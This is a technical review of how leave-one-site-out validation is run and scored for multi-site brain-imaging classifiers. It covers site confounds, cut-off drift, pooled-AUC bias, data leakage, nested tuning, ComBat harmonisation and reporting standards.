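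1. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts autism from age, sex and site, without any brain data. Its output for a person is called the propensity score.
2. They paired each autistic person with a control who had nearly the same score, which left 145 pairs.
3. They sorted the pairs by score and cut them into ten groups of equal size.
4. They trained a classifier on the brain data of five groups and tested it on each of the other five separately. They did this for all 252 ways of choosing five groups out of ten.

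Each group has equal numbers of patients and controls, with similar ages and sites, so a classifier gains nothing from recognising where a scan was made. Accuracy still depended on who was in the training set. The AUC fell as the distance between the propensity scores of the test group and the training groups grew, with a correlation of −0.67. The classifiers were right about 68% of the time when the groups were close, but labelled most people as controls when they were far apart.

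Statistical correction for age, sex and site did little to change this. The correlation was −0.54 after Benkarim and colleagues subtracted the linear effects of these variables, and −0.60 after they used ComBat to correct for site. They did not expect a large change because they had already matched the groups on the same variables.

The same analysis gave the opposite result in the Healthy Brain Network, a study of children and adolescents at three sites, where AUC rose with distance (correlation 0.41). Only 126 people remained after matching. When Benkarim and colleagues analysed girls and boys separately, AUC fell with distance in both groups, as it had in ABIDE, where almost everyone was male. Sex therefore probably caused the reversal.

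The correlations are also less certain than they look. The 1,260 test results from the 252 training sets all come from the same ten groups of 29 people in ABIDE. And a propensity score condenses age, sex and site into one number, so two people can have the same score for different reasons. The experiment is good evidence that a difference in participants can lower accuracy without any site shortcut, but it doesn't show how many points accuracy falls for a given difference in age.

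### When only the cut-off is wrong

A model's accuracy can also fall when it still ranks patients above controls but its scores at the new site are all too high or too low. In Li and Wang's results, the model had an AUC of 0.84 at the held-out San Diego site, one of the highest, but an accuracy of only 59%. It labelled every control correctly but only a third of the autistic people, so its scores were too low for the cut-off. At the first Leuven collection its scores were too high, and it identified 93% of autistic people but only 36% of controls.

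Across Li and Wang's 19 sites, the average AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.74 in the random split. Accuracy fell by about four points, to 66.6% from what must have been about 70.5%. Li and Wang give 73% for the random split, but that can't be right, because overall accuracy has to lie between the shares of patients and controls labelled correctly, which they report as 70% and 71%. The small change in AUC suggests that misplaced cut-offs account for much of the fall in accuracy.

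*The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI May Be Inflated* contains a more extreme case of the same problem. This study predicts head motion, not autism. It uses a straight line to estimate how much each of 935 ABIDE participants moved in the scanner from their IQ, fits the line on 18 sites and tests it on the remaining one. The measure of success is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is a person's actual motion, ŷᵢ the predicted motion and ȳ the average at the held-out site. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a rule that gives everyone the site's average. It was negative at all 19 sites, from −0.008 at one of the Michigan collections to −3.78 at a site with only five people.

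This result seems to prove that the relation between IQ and motion doesn't carry over to new sites, but most of it may come from differences in average motion. The fitted line is nearly flat, at 0.00125 mm less motion per IQ point. A difference of 15 IQ points changes the prediction by 0.02 mm, while people at a typical site differ from each other by about 0.13 mm, so even a correct line could explain only about 2% of the variation. If the prediction is close to a constant c for everyone, then

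R² ≈ −(ȳ − c)² / s²,

where s is the standard deviation of motion at the site. Average motion over all sites is 0.13 mm. At a site that averages 0.20 mm with a standard deviation of 0.13 mm, R² would be about −(0.07 / 0.13)² = −0.29, whatever the relation between IQ and motion there.

According to the study, a negative R² on held-out sites doesn't prove that IQ and motion are unrelated within each site. The relation is almost absent in the half of the sample from sites with little motion, but its slope is about twice the overall slope at the sites with the most motion.

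### The report of 82.0%

Rahman and colleagues' 82.0% is almost ten points higher than the next best result in the table. They use 871 people, the same number as Zhang and colleagues, following Abraham and colleagues' selection. If we weight each site by its size instead of equally, the network classifies 725 of the 871 people correctly, or 83.2%, so the fall from 84.4% is only about one point.

The network represents each person as a point in a graph and connects people according to their age, sex and site. It learns how strong each connection should be and mixes information between connected people, separately for functional and structural scans. It then combines the two using an attention step, which learns which structural information to add to each functional result. The network cannot use site as a shortcut in the held-out test, and Rahman and colleagues avoided a common form of leakage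 by selecting the brain features using only the training participants' data.

Even so, there are good reasons to doubt the figure. The paper reports that in the random-split test the network correctly labelled 85.2% of autistic people and 87.0% of controls. Its overall accuracy must lie between these two numbers, but the reported 84.4% is lower than both. The three figures can't all describe the same predictions, and the results for two simpler ways of combining the scans have the same problem.

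Adding age, sex and site to the structural scans also raised the network's accuracy by a surprisingly large amount, from 73.3% to 81.0%. Yet site predicts little in ABIDE, and the average ages of the two groups differ by less than a year at the four sites that Benkarim and colleagues used.

The connections may help legitimately, by letting the network compare a person with others from the same scanner. But Rahman and colleagues don't explain how they connected held-out people to a graph they had built from the training people. If each prediction depends on the other people tested at the same time, a hospital couldn't use the network on a single patient.

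The network's results at individual sites are also unusual. It correctly classified 42 of the 44 people from Trinity College Dublin (95.5%), where the four networks that Zhang and colleagues tested scored between 55% and 64%. Its scores also vary more between sites than chance would predict. The sum of squared distances is 37, compared with about 16 expected from chance alone and 11 for ASD-SWNet.

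The 82.0% score is therefore weak evidence of how well brain scans can identify autism at a new site. The other five networks scored between 64% and 72%, which is a more believable range. Even 72% may be too high, because Zhang and colleagues used each held-out site as the validation set during training.

### Scores that barely fall

Some recent studies report almost no fall. In *Intelligent diagnosis of major depressive disorder with edge convolution and contrastive learning*, accuracy on resting-state scans was 67.8% in ordinary cross-validation and 66.2% when each of ten Chinese hospitals was held out in turn. Both are clearly above the 51.5% expected from calling everyone a patient, as the sample has 597 patients and 563 controls. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the 1.6-point difference could easily be chance.

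The ADHD study *Four-Source Voxel-Level 3D-CNN With Hierarchical Feature Fusion* reports slightly higher accuracy with sites held out (76.54%) than in a random five-fold test (74.80%), but the two tests covered different sets of people. The random test used 768 people at seven sites, where calling everyone healthy would be right 63.5% of the time. The held-out figure is the average across the five sites that had scanned both patients and controls, with 620 people in total, where calling everyone healthy would be right only 54.8% of the time.

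A fairer comparison uses all seven sites in both tests. The held-out accuracy, weighted by site size, is then 75.8%, one percentage point above the random-split score. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The rise is larger at the five mixed sites. In the random test, the network correctly labelled 65.2% of patients and 78.4% of controls. At these rates, it would correctly label about 72.5% of the people at the five sites, compared with a weighted average of 77.0% when the sites were held out. Leaving a site out of training shouldn't make a model more accurate there.

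How the researchers chose the final version of the network may explain part of this rise. In the random test, they kept the version that did best on the same people they tested it on. Accuracy could drop from 74.9% to 69.7% from one round of training to the next while the AUC stayed the same. The best score out of 100 rounds is therefore partly due to chance, which affects scores more in smaller groups. If the researchers did the same in the held-out test, it would have raised the scores of the smaller sites most.

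The researchers argue that a model that relied mainly on site would have done worse at an unfamiliar site. A small gap between the scores at familiar and unfamiliar sites is evidence against heavy reliance on site, provided both scores come from the same people and the same procedure.

A small fall doesn't show that the model has learned the disease, because a misleading clue can be present at every site. In the ADHD data, 79.4% of patients with the combined type were boys, compared with 47.2% of controls. A rule that calls every boy a patient and every girl healthy would have a balanced accuracy of 66%, or 59% in a smaller subset that the researchers could match to their own participants, where the sex difference was smaller. The network's balanced accuracy in the random test was 72%. The UK Biobank and Cam-CAN experiments showed that sex can be predicted fairly well from a structural scan,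 and the researchers did not correct for sex or age in the ADHD data. Much of the network's success could therefore come from recognising boys, which would work just as well at a new site.

The same could be true of medication, education or head motion in the depression data, if patients at all ten hospitals differ from controls in the same way. A model can also have no gap because it has learned almost nothing, as happened with unmedicated patients in the ENIGMA study of depression.

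### Checks that separate the causes

Researchers can find out how much of a fall comes from differences in the share of patients at each site by computing the AUC separately for each site in the random-split test. Within one site, recognising the site gives the model no advantage. If the AUC is high for the pooled data but much lower within each site, the model was probably using differences between sites. Researchers can then compare the AUC within a site with the AUC for the same people when the site is held out. Any remaining fall must come from something else, such as an unfamiliar scanner or different patients. Single sites are too small for this comparison, so researchers have to average over sites. Even for New York's 172 people, an AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.04.

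Belov and colleagues trained and tested a model within one site, which also keeps the scanner and the recruitment the same. But a low score there is hard to interpret because the model has so few people to learn from.

Site-balanced resampling removes the shortcut. Researchers draw a sample with equal numbers of patients and controls at every site, as Belov and colleagues did in their balanced test, and then hold out whole sites from it. If accuracy still falls, differences between sites in the share of patients can't be the cause. Researchers should repeat the draw many times, since each one leaves people out. They should also compare the result with that from an unbalanced sample of the same size, to allow for the smaller training set.

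Learning curves show how training set size affects accuracy. Researchers train the model on, say, 200, 400, 600 and 800 people and plot its accuracy at each size. If the curve is flat between the sizes that the two tests used, a smaller training set can't explain the fall.

The mix of people matters as well as their number. Benkarim and colleagues trained on between two and eight of their ten ABIDE groups. As they added more people, the AUC on the remaining groups fell if the training groups had similar propensity scores and rose if the scores were very different. It is therefore useful to plot a second curve that keeps the number of people fixed, at 400 for example, while increasing the number of sites they come from. If accuracy on held-out sites rises along this curve, the model needs more varied training data.

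Researchers can separate the scanner's effect from differences between the people scanned by sending the same volunteers, known as travelling subjects, to several sites and comparing the scores that a fixed model gives each person. If all scores at a site move up or down together, a new cut-off may be enough to restore accuracy. If the volunteers' ranking changes, a new cut-off won't help. When all the volunteers are healthy, as in Yamashita and colleagues' Japanese study, the test can't show whether a new scanner hides signs of the disease.

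Researchers need information other than scans to measure differences between sites in illness severity and diagnostic practice. To account for severity, they can compare only patients with similar symptom scores, if the sites used the same scale. Measuring diagnostic disagreement requires clinicians from one site to assess patients from another without knowing the original diagnosis.

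## How should a leave-one-site-out test be run and scored?

Two teams can hold out the same sites, train the same kind of model and still report different results, because the method does not specify how to combine scores across sites or how to choose a model's settings without using the test site.

### Combining the scores of different sites

Suppose a model is right about 112 of 172 people at one held-out site (65%) and 9 of 11 people at another (82%). The average of the two site scores is 73.5%, but the model is right about only 66% of all 183 people. The site average estimates how the model would do at a typical new hospital, while the pooled score estimates how it would do for a typical person in the collection. A hospital considering the model will usually care more about the site average, but that figure is noisier because the 11 people count as much as the 172.

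Averaging the site accuracies, weighted by site size, gives the same number as pooling all the predictions, but this isn't true of the AUC. A site's AUC compares only its own patients and controls, whereas a pooled AUC also compares patients at one site with controls at another. With ten equally large sites that each have as many patients as controls, nine out of ten pairs in the pooled AUC cross sites. The pooled AUC therefore depends on whether a score of, say, 0.6 means the same thing at every site. A clinic only has to rank the people who come to it, so the average of the site AUCs is usually more relevant.

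AUC and balanced accuracy both require patients and controls, so neither can be computed for a site that has only one group. Two averages may therefore cover different sites, which can distort a comparison without anyone noticing. The classifier in *Automated quality control of T1-weighted brain MRI scans for clinical research datasets* decides whether to accept or reject a scan. Its balanced accuracy averaged 85.6% across sites when training and test data came from the same sites, and 78.2% when the researchers held out each site in turn. The first average covers only eight of the 11 sites, because the random test set had no rejected scans from the other three. The second covers all 11, including one with a single rejected scan among 62, so that scan determines half of the site's score.

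Researchers can keep sites that have only patients or only controls in the training data throughout, as Hahn and colleagues did for alcohol dependence, or hold them out and report only the share of people the model labels correctly. Joining a patient-only site and a control-only site into one fold gives an AUC, but that AUC compares every patient with controls from a different scanner.

Li and Wang's results showed that a badly placed cut-off can lower accuracy at a site where the model ranks people well. Reguig, Chupin and colleagues (2022), in *Learning brain MRI quality control*, trained a classifier on ABIDE to detect faulty scans and applied it to CATI, a large French collection. The best cut-off, meaning the one with the largest difference between the share of faulty scans caught and the share of good scans wrongly flagged, was 0.25 at one site and 0.8 at another. Setting the cut-off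 separately for each held-out site uses diagnoses that a new hospital wouldn't have, so researchers should set it using the training sites alone.

### How guessing can score 20%

The earlier example had four sites with 100 people each, where 80% were patients at A and B and 20% at C and D. A model that recognised the sites could score 80% on a random split. In a leave-one-site-out test, a model that has learned nothing from the scans and gives everyone the more common diagnosis in its training data scores 20% at every site. When A is held out, 120 of the remaining 300 people are patients, so the model calls everyone at A a control and is correct for 20 people. When C is held out, 180 of the remaining 300 are patients, so it calls everyone at C a patient and is correct for 20 people.

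The same happens if the model outputs a probability instead of a diagnosis. It gives everyone at A and B a score of 0.4 and everyone at C and D 0.6, which are the shares of patients in the training data. All scores within a site are equal, so every site's AUC is 0.50. But in the pooled data, most patients have the lower score. Of the 40,000 pairs of a patient and a control, the patient has the higher score in 1,600 and the scores are tied in 12,800. Each tie counts as half, so the pooled AUC is (1,600 + 6,400) / 40,000 = 0.20.

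Removing a site always pushes the balance of the training data the other way. If the whole dataset has N people and a share p of patients, and the held-out site has n people and a share pₛ of patients, the share in the training data is

p₍train₎ = p + [n / (N − n)] · (p − pₛ).

For site A this is 0.5 + (1/3)(0.5 − 0.8) = 0.4. The effect is strongest for large sites with an unusual mix of people.

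Pooling scores across held-out sites can also bias the AUC in real data. Of the 668 people from ADHD-200 whom Brown and colleagues analysed, 36% were patients. That share falls to 30% in the training data when New York University is held out, and rises to 40% when Pittsburgh, which contributed only controls, is held out. A model that gave everyone the share of patients in its training data as a score would have a pooled AUC of 0.31 over the seven sites, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

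*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) examines the same problem in tests that leave out one person at a time. In a dataset of 250 people, removing one person changes the share of patients by less than half a percentage point. Yet penalised logistic regressions trained on random numbers with random labels had an average AUC of 0.23, where a fair test would give 0.5. With nothing to learn, such a model predicts roughly the share of patients in its training data for everyone. That share is slightly lower when the held-out person is a patient, so patients tend to score lower than other people. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, even a tiny difference can lower it. Random forests were much less affected, with an average AUC of 0.48.

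Austin and colleagues found that the bias weakens as more people are left out at once, but they chose those people at random, so larger groups resembled the whole dataset. A single site often differs from the whole dataset, and in the four-site example the bias is severe even though each fold has 100 people.

Pooling scores across sites can also make a model that has learned something real look useless. Suppose a model's scores separate patients from controls with an AUC of 0.65 within every site and contain no information about the site. Its log-odds also include a constant set by the proportion of patients in the training data, which is log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 for people at A and B and +0.41 for people at C and D. If the scores are normally distributed, the pooled AUC is about 0.41. Averaging the four site AUCs gives the correct 0.65.

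Balanced accuracy within each site also gives the pure guesser the correct score of 50%, but plain accuracy doesn't, however researchers average it. They can prevent the problem by training on equal numbers of patients and controls in every round. With site A held out, this means dropping 60 of the 180 controls, a fifth of the training data. Giving the smaller group more weight in training has a similar effect without discarding anyone. Austin and colleagues balance their training sets by removing one randomly chosen person whose label is the opposite of the test person's. In 49 public datasets, this raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81.

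They advise against rescaling a model's predictions afterwards, although this seems simpler. With a classifier that copies the label of the most similar person in the training data, rescaling gave AUCs above 0.5 on random data, and above 0.8 when one group was much larger than the other.

Guessing can score well below 50%, so researchers need to find out what scores chance produces in their own data. They can shuffle the diagnoses among the people within each site, rerun the whole test, and repeat this many times. This keeps each site's share of patients the same but removes the link between brain and diagnosis.

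### How uncertain the score is

At a site with 25 people, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 9.2 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 18 points either way. The margin falls to about 9 points with 100 people and 4.5 with 400.

The average over sites is more certain. In the study of scan quality, balanced accuracy averaged 78.2% over 11 held-out sites, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points. The standard error of the average is 8.3 / √11 = 2.5 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 5.6 points after allowing for the small number of sites. But a hospital considering the classifier needs to know how well it would work there. If site scores follow a bell curve, the 95% range for a new site's score is about 59% to 98%. Part of this range is due to chance, because several sites had very few rejected scans.

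Researchers can estimate how much accuracy truly differs between sites by subtracting the variance expected from chance from the observed variance. If ten sites of 25 people have accuracies with a standard deviation of 12 points, and chance alone would produce 9.2, the real differences have a standard deviation of about √(12² − 9.2²) = 7.7 points.

All these margins are approximate because the folds share training data. With ten sites, any two of the ten models share eight of their nine training sites, so one odd site affects nearly every model. Nadeau and Bengio proved in 2003 that, for repeated random splits, no general formula based on the test errors gives an unbiased estimate of the variance. *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (2016) reaches the same conclusion for k-fold cross-validation. The true margins are probably wider than the simple formulas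 give.

### Does the test predict performance at a new source?

Leave-one-site-out validation should be less biased than a random split but also less stable. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, measured both using 103,438 electrocardiograms from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They set one source aside and estimated performance from the other four in two ways, by splitting them into four random folds and by holding out each source in turn. Then they trained a final model on all four and tested it on the fifth. The error of each estimate was its AUC minus the final model's AUC on the fifth source. They repeated this for every source and for four kinds of model.

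| Model | Random folds: average error | Held-out sources: average error | Random folds: spread of errors | Held-out sources: spread of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | −0.006 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | +0.001 | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Boosted decision trees | +0.068 | +0.004 | 0.033 | 0.026 |

These figures average the AUC over the separate diagnoses. Random folds overestimated the AUC for every model, while holding out sources gave an average error close to zero. The spread of the errors was larger with held-out sources for three of the four models. Leinonen and colleagues combined average error and spread as √(average error² + spread²), and holding out sources scored better on this measure for all four models. The same was true when they computed a single AUC over all diagnoses together.

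For the residual network, the combined error was still 0.137, so an estimate that is right on average can be far off for a particular hospital. The evidence also comes from only five sources, three of them Chinese, and each spread is calculated from only five errors.

Leinonen and colleagues expect held-out scores to slightly underestimate the final model's performance, because the model in each fold is trained on one fewer data source. With 20 sites this hardly matters, but with two or three, leaving one out removes much of the variety in the training data. Adding folds can't fix this without adding sites, because each fold holds out a different one.

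### Comparing two models

Papers often use scores from held-out sites to argue that a new model beats older ones. They usually support this with a paired t-test on two models' scores across folds, which treats the folds as independent. Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues, in *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, tested how often this test gives a "significant" difference between models that are equally good by design.

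In one study, researchers trained a logistic regression on brain scans and made two copies. They added a small random vector to the weights of one copy and subtracted the same vector from the other, so neither had a built-in advantage. They then compared the copies while varying the number of folds and the number of repetitions with new random folds. The tasks were to identify Alzheimer's disease in ADNI, autism in ABIDE, and sex in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development data.

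Repeating the cross-validation more times made the t-test more likely to show a significant difference. When the task was identifying sex, the share of significant results rose by an average of 49 percentage points between one repetition and ten, although every repetition used the same people. A corrected t-test that allows for overlapping folds gave fewer significant results, but its results still depended on the set-up. For any one random vector, one copy will be slightly better than the other, so not every significant result is a false alarm. But repeating a test on the same people adds little new evidence, so a significance test shouldn't count each repetition as new data.

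Jafrasteh and colleagues also compared five ordinary classifiers using 25 cross-validation set-ups and four statistical tests, which gave 100 combinations. In the sex-classification task, every pair of classifiers differed significantly under at least one combination, but no pair did under all 100. Researchers who try several combinations can therefore nearly always find one that favours their model.

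Leave-one-site-out validation gives researchers less freedom in choosing folds, because there is only one way to hold out each site once. They can still train each network several times from different random starting weights, but they should average those runs instead of counting them as extra folds. A simple way to compare two models is to count the sites at which each did better. If the models are equally good and there are no ties, one of them will do better at eight or more of ten sites about 11% of the time, and at nine or more about 2% of the time. This test assumes that sites are independent, which is only roughly true because the folds share training data.

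### Leaks that survive holding out sites

Holding out a site keeps its people out of the training set, but information about them can still reach the model. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, demonstrates this with simulated data from 40 people, each measured three times. The split is correct because all of a person's measurements stay in the same fold. With predictors that are mostly noise, the model's AUC is 0.54. Adding each person's average outcome as a predictor raises the AUC to 0.92 with the same folds.

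A common but subtle leak in brain imaging is to stop training a network when its score on the held-out site is highest, as Zhang and colleagues did when they used each held-out ABIDE site as the validation set. Suppose ten versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 65%. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 80% on average at a site with 25 people and about 71% at a site with 172. Successive rounds of training produce similar predictions, so the real inflation is smaller.

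Choosing a model's settings can leak information about the held-out hospital in the same way. *Intelligent diagnosis of major depressive disorder with edge convolution and contrastive learning* describes trying values from 0.05 to 0.40 for a setting that controls how many brain connections the network ignores. The researchers kept 0.2 because it performed best, and they don't mention setting aside any data for the search. If they used all ten hospitals in the search, each held-out hospital had already influenced the model tested on it.

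The researchers who developed the scan quality classifier disclose a similar shortcut. For their leave-one-site-out test, they reused the settings and feature ranking from a classifier trained on all 11 sites. They also kept 80 features because that number did best on the test scans. Balanced accuracy on those scans was 87.7% with 80 features and averaged 85.2% over all the numbers they tried, so choosing 80 probably inflated the result by two or three points at most. They repeated the test with everything trained from scratch and report those results in a supplement.

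How much a leak matters depends on its type. Korkmaz cites Rosenblatt and colleagues (2024), who deliberately introduced several leaks and measured the effect on predictions of age, reasoning ability and attention problems from resting-state brain connections. They used four large datasets of children and young people, and scored the predictions by the correlation r between predicted and actual values, which is 0 if the predictions are useless. The table gives results for one dataset of about 400 to 600 people.

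| Analysis | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | r = 0.01 | r = 0.30 | r = 0.80 |
| Features chosen using all the data | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| 20% of people duplicated | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Relatives in both training and test data | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Effects of other variables removed using all the data | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Choosing features with the test people included made a useless model for attention problems look moderately good, but it hardly mattered for age, where the model was already accurate. Most psychiatric diagnoses are closer to attention problems than to age, so selecting "the connections that differ most between patients and controls" before holding out sites is among the most damaging mistakes. The effect was smallest in the largest dataset, because with almost 8,000 people the same features stand out whichever people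 are left out.

Rosenblatt and colleagues also found that correcting for site using all the data instead of only the training data changed r by at most 0.01. Leakage through site correction could be much larger for models that diagnose disease in a collection like ADHD-200, where site and diagnosis are linked. In most of Rosenblatt and colleagues' data, omitting the site correction entirely also made almost no difference, so site had little influence on these predictions. Their folds also mixed people from all sites, and none of their outcomes was a diagnosis whose frequency differed between sites because of how researchers recruited patients.

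Graph networks leak test data if the graph includes people from the test set during training, because the network adapts to their scans even without their diagnoses. This can be legitimate if a new hospital would also collect a batch of scans before using the model, but then the researchers should state that the model needs one.

Sites may also share a study protocol. Suppose in the four-site example that A and B belong to one study and use the same scanner settings, while C and D belong to another. When A is held out, the model can learn from B, C and D that the first study's settings go with patients. It then classifies everyone at A as a patient, which is correct for 80 of the 100 people. The same happens at the other three sites, so the leave-one-site-out accuracy is 80% even though the model has learned nothing about the disease. The AUC within each site would still be 0.50, which is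 another reason to report it.

Sites from the same study can be similar. In the scan quality study, seven of the 11 sites are groups of ADNI scanners. Fewer than 13% of the classifier's 80 features differed significantly in distribution between any two of these groups, compared with more than 67% between any two sites outside ADNI. Some ADNI groups are small, which makes differences harder to detect, but holding out one group while training on the other six is probably an easier test than holding out a new study. When sites belong to a few large studies, researchers should hold out one whole study at a time.

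The same person can appear at two sites. If each scanner counts as a site, for example, an ADNI participant scanned before and after a scanner replacement belongs to both. All of a person's scans should be on the same side of the split.

### Nested site-wise tuning

Researchers can choose model settings without leaking information from the test site by running a second leave-one-site-out test inside the first, which is called nested cross-validation. With ten sites, they hold out one and run the inner test on the other nine to choose the settings. They then retrain the model on all nine with those settings, test it on the held-out site, and repeat the process until each site has been held out once.

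1. Set aside site 1. Nothing from it may influence any of the choices in steps 2 to 4.
2. Among the other nine sites, hold out site 2. Train one model for each candidate setting on the remaining eight and score each model on site 2.
3. Repeat step 2 until each of the nine sites has been held out once, then choose the setting with the best average over the nine site scores. Use the same predictions to fix the cut-off.
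4. Train a new model with this setting on all nine sites, selecting the features again from these nine.
5. Test that model once on site 1 and record the result, whatever it is.
6. Start again with site 2 set aside, and continue until every site has been the test site.

With ten sites and five candidate settings, each round takes 9 × 5 + 1 = 46 training runs, so the whole test takes 460 runs instead of ten. This is practical for a linear classifier but requires a lot of computation for a large network. A faster version sets aside one or two of the nine training sites for choosing the settings and when to stop training, instead of rotating through all nine. The choice is then noisier, but the test site still has no influence on it.

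The settings may differ across the ten rounds. This is acceptable because the test evaluates the whole procedure, including how settings are chosen. To build the model for actual use, researchers apply steps 2 to 4 to all ten sites.

The inner loop should average the AUCs of single sites instead of pooling their predictions. Austin and colleagues found that the shifting balance of the training data lowers the scores of strongly penalised models most, because their predictions stay closest to the average. On random data, logistic regressions with a strong penalty had an AUC of 0, while those with the weakest penalty averaged 0.48. Pooling therefore favours weak penalties and more complicated models, which are most likely to learn the peculiarities of the training sites.

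Some evidence suggests that the inner loop should also hold out whole sites. Reguig and colleagues compared this approach with using five random inner folds. For classifiers trained on 17 or 60 sites, the choice made almost no difference. For one trained on only three scanners, whole-site inner folds gave an AUC of 0.76 on ABIDE and random ones gave 0.62. Tuning on random folds had led to a version that discarded 17 features, while tuning on whole-site folds had kept them all. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out the preprocessing that adjusts features separately for each site. Holding out sites in the inner loop therefore seems most useful when there are few sites and some of the candidate settings involve site corrections.

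### What to report

Medical statisticians have long used a similar procedure called internal-external cross-validation. They hold out each hospital or study in turn, then build the final model on all the data. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) presents a checklist for such studies called TRIPOD-Cluster, where a cluster is a hospital, region or study. Debray and colleagues surveyed 77 statisticians, epidemiologists, physicians and journal editors to help develop it. The checklist covers what researchers should report and does not prescribe methods.

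The TRIPOD-Cluster checklist includes a description of the people at each cluster, which readers need to interpret differences between site scores. Its companion paper, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, gives the example of a model that predicts poor outcomes after brain injury. The model's AUC was 0.740 in the trial used to build it and 0.779 in a second trial, largely because the patients in the second trial varied more and were easier to rank. A high AUC at one held-out site may likewise mean that its patients were severely ill and its controls very healthy.

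For a brain imaging model tested on held-out sites, the TRIPOD-Cluster items and the problems described above suggest reporting the following:

- what counts as a site, and which sites share a study, a scanner or a protocol;
- the numbers of patients and controls at each site, with their ages, sex, treatment and scanning dates;
- every step that learned something from the data, including feature selection and harmonisation, and which people it used;
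- how the researchers chose the settings, the cut-off and the moment to stop training;
- the score for each site with its margin of error, and what they did with sites that had only one group;
- the average over sites, how they weighted it, and how much the sites differ beyond chance;
- the random-split score and the site-only baseline for the same people;
- how they trained the final model, and on which data, if any, they tested it.

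## Can site effects be removed from the data?

Researchers can try to make the data from different sites alike before they train a model, which is called harmonisation. Standard methods remove differences in the average and spread of each measurement fairly well if every site scanned at least a few dozen people and recruited a similar mix. They are least reliable when the share of patients differs between sites, because scanner effects and disease effects then look the same in the data. In the largest studies of depression, harmonisation did not make models more accurate at unseen sites.

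### How ComBat works

The most used method is ComBat. It comes from genetics, and Bayer and colleagues describe how brain researchers took it up from 2017. It works on one feature at a time, such as the thickness of one region. For person i at site s, it splits the measured value y into parts:

yᵢₛ = α + xᵢβ + γₛ + δₛεᵢₛ.

Here α is the overall mean and xᵢβ is the effect of covariates, which are known characteristics of the person such as age and sex. The site adds a shift γₛ and stretches or shrinks the remaining variation ε by a factor δₛ. After estimating all of these from the data, ComBat takes out the two site terms:

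corrected y = (y − α − xβ − γₛ) / δₛ + α + xβ.

Suppose a region is 2.50 mm thick on average and loses 0.005 mm with each year of age. The expected thickness for a person 20 years older than average is 2.40 mm. The person's scan gives 2.58 mm, but this site's measurements run 0.08 mm too high and vary 1.25 times as much as they should. Subtracting the expected thickness and the site's shift leaves 0.10 mm. Dividing by 1.25 gives 0.08 mm, so the corrected thickness is 2.40 + 0.08 = 2.48 mm.

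A small site gives poor estimates of its own shift, so ComBat pulls the shift of each feature towards the site's average shift across all features:

γ* = (nτ²γ̂ + δ²γ̄) / (nτ² + δ²),

where n is the number of people at the site, γ̂ the shift estimated from this feature alone, γ̄ the average shift over all features, and τ² the variance of the shifts. If γ̂ is 0.8 standard deviations, γ̄ is 0.2, τ² is 0.04 and δ² is 1, a site with 20 people gets a shift of 0.47 and a site with 500 people gets 0.77. Bayer and colleagues advise against using ComBat with fewer than about 20 people per site. They also recommend harmonising thicknesses and volumes separately, because features on very different scales shouldn't influence each other's estimates.

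ComBat preserves the effects of only the covariates that researchers enter. If patients at one site have been ill for longer and researchers don't enter the duration of illness, ComBat removes its effect along with the scanner's. It also assumes that a scanner shifts everyone's measurements by the same amount, whatever their age or diagnosis.

Two extensions relax other assumptions. ComBat-GAM replaces the straight line xβ with a smooth curve, which matters for studies that span the whole lifespan, because the brain doesn't change at a constant rate. CovBat also corrects site differences in how features vary together. For example, two regions might have a correlation of +0.6 at one site and −0.6 at another. After ComBat, each region has the same average and spread at both sites, but a scan with both regions above average, or both below, more likely comes from the first site. Guessing the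 site this way is right about 70% of the time. CovBat runs ComBat first, then finds the main patterns in which the features vary together (their principal components) and adjusts each pattern's average and spread per site.

The study that introduced CovBat used data from three scanners, and a classifier was less able to tell them apart after CovBat than after ComBat. But Bayer and colleagues note that CovBat can make scanners easier to identify when a sample has fewer than about 25 people and many features.

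### When the aim is prediction

ComBat is well suited to comparing group averages. *Individualized cortical gradient and network topology reveal symptom-linked disruptions and neurobiological subtypes* is a typical case. This 2026 study of schizophrenia harmonised cortical thickness from 36 ENIGMA sites together, with diagnosis, age and sex as covariates. The researchers knew every diagnosis and did not use the harmonised data to predict one. The same procedure causes problems when testing a diagnostic model.

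Fitting ComBat on all the data before splitting them leaks information, because the test participants then influence the correction. Serra, Mainas and colleagues warn of this in their work on autism, *Effect of data harmonization of multicentric dataset in ASD/TD classification*. The size of the leak depends on the data. As the last section described, Rosenblatt and colleagues found that correcting for site on all the data had hardly any effect, but their outcomes weren't tied to particular sites.

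ComBat needs scans from a site to estimate that site's shift. If researchers harmonise the whole dataset before holding out sites, information from the held-out sites leaks into the harmonisation, and the leave-one-site-out test no longer measures how the model would do at a hospital that has contributed no scans.

Entering the diagnosis as a covariate is a more serious leak, because the correction then uses the label the model is meant to predict. Suppose the disease thins the region in the earlier example by 0.05 mm. If we enter the person as a control, the corrected thickness is 2.48 mm as before. If we enter the same person as a patient, the expected value is 2.35 mm. Dividing the remaining 0.15 mm by 1.25 gives 0.12 mm, so the corrected thickness is 2.47 mm. The difference is only 0.01 mm, but at this site the correction moves every feature slightly towards the value expected for the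 person's label, and a classifier with thousands of features can add up these small changes. Nobody could run this correction in a clinic, where the diagnosis is not yet known.

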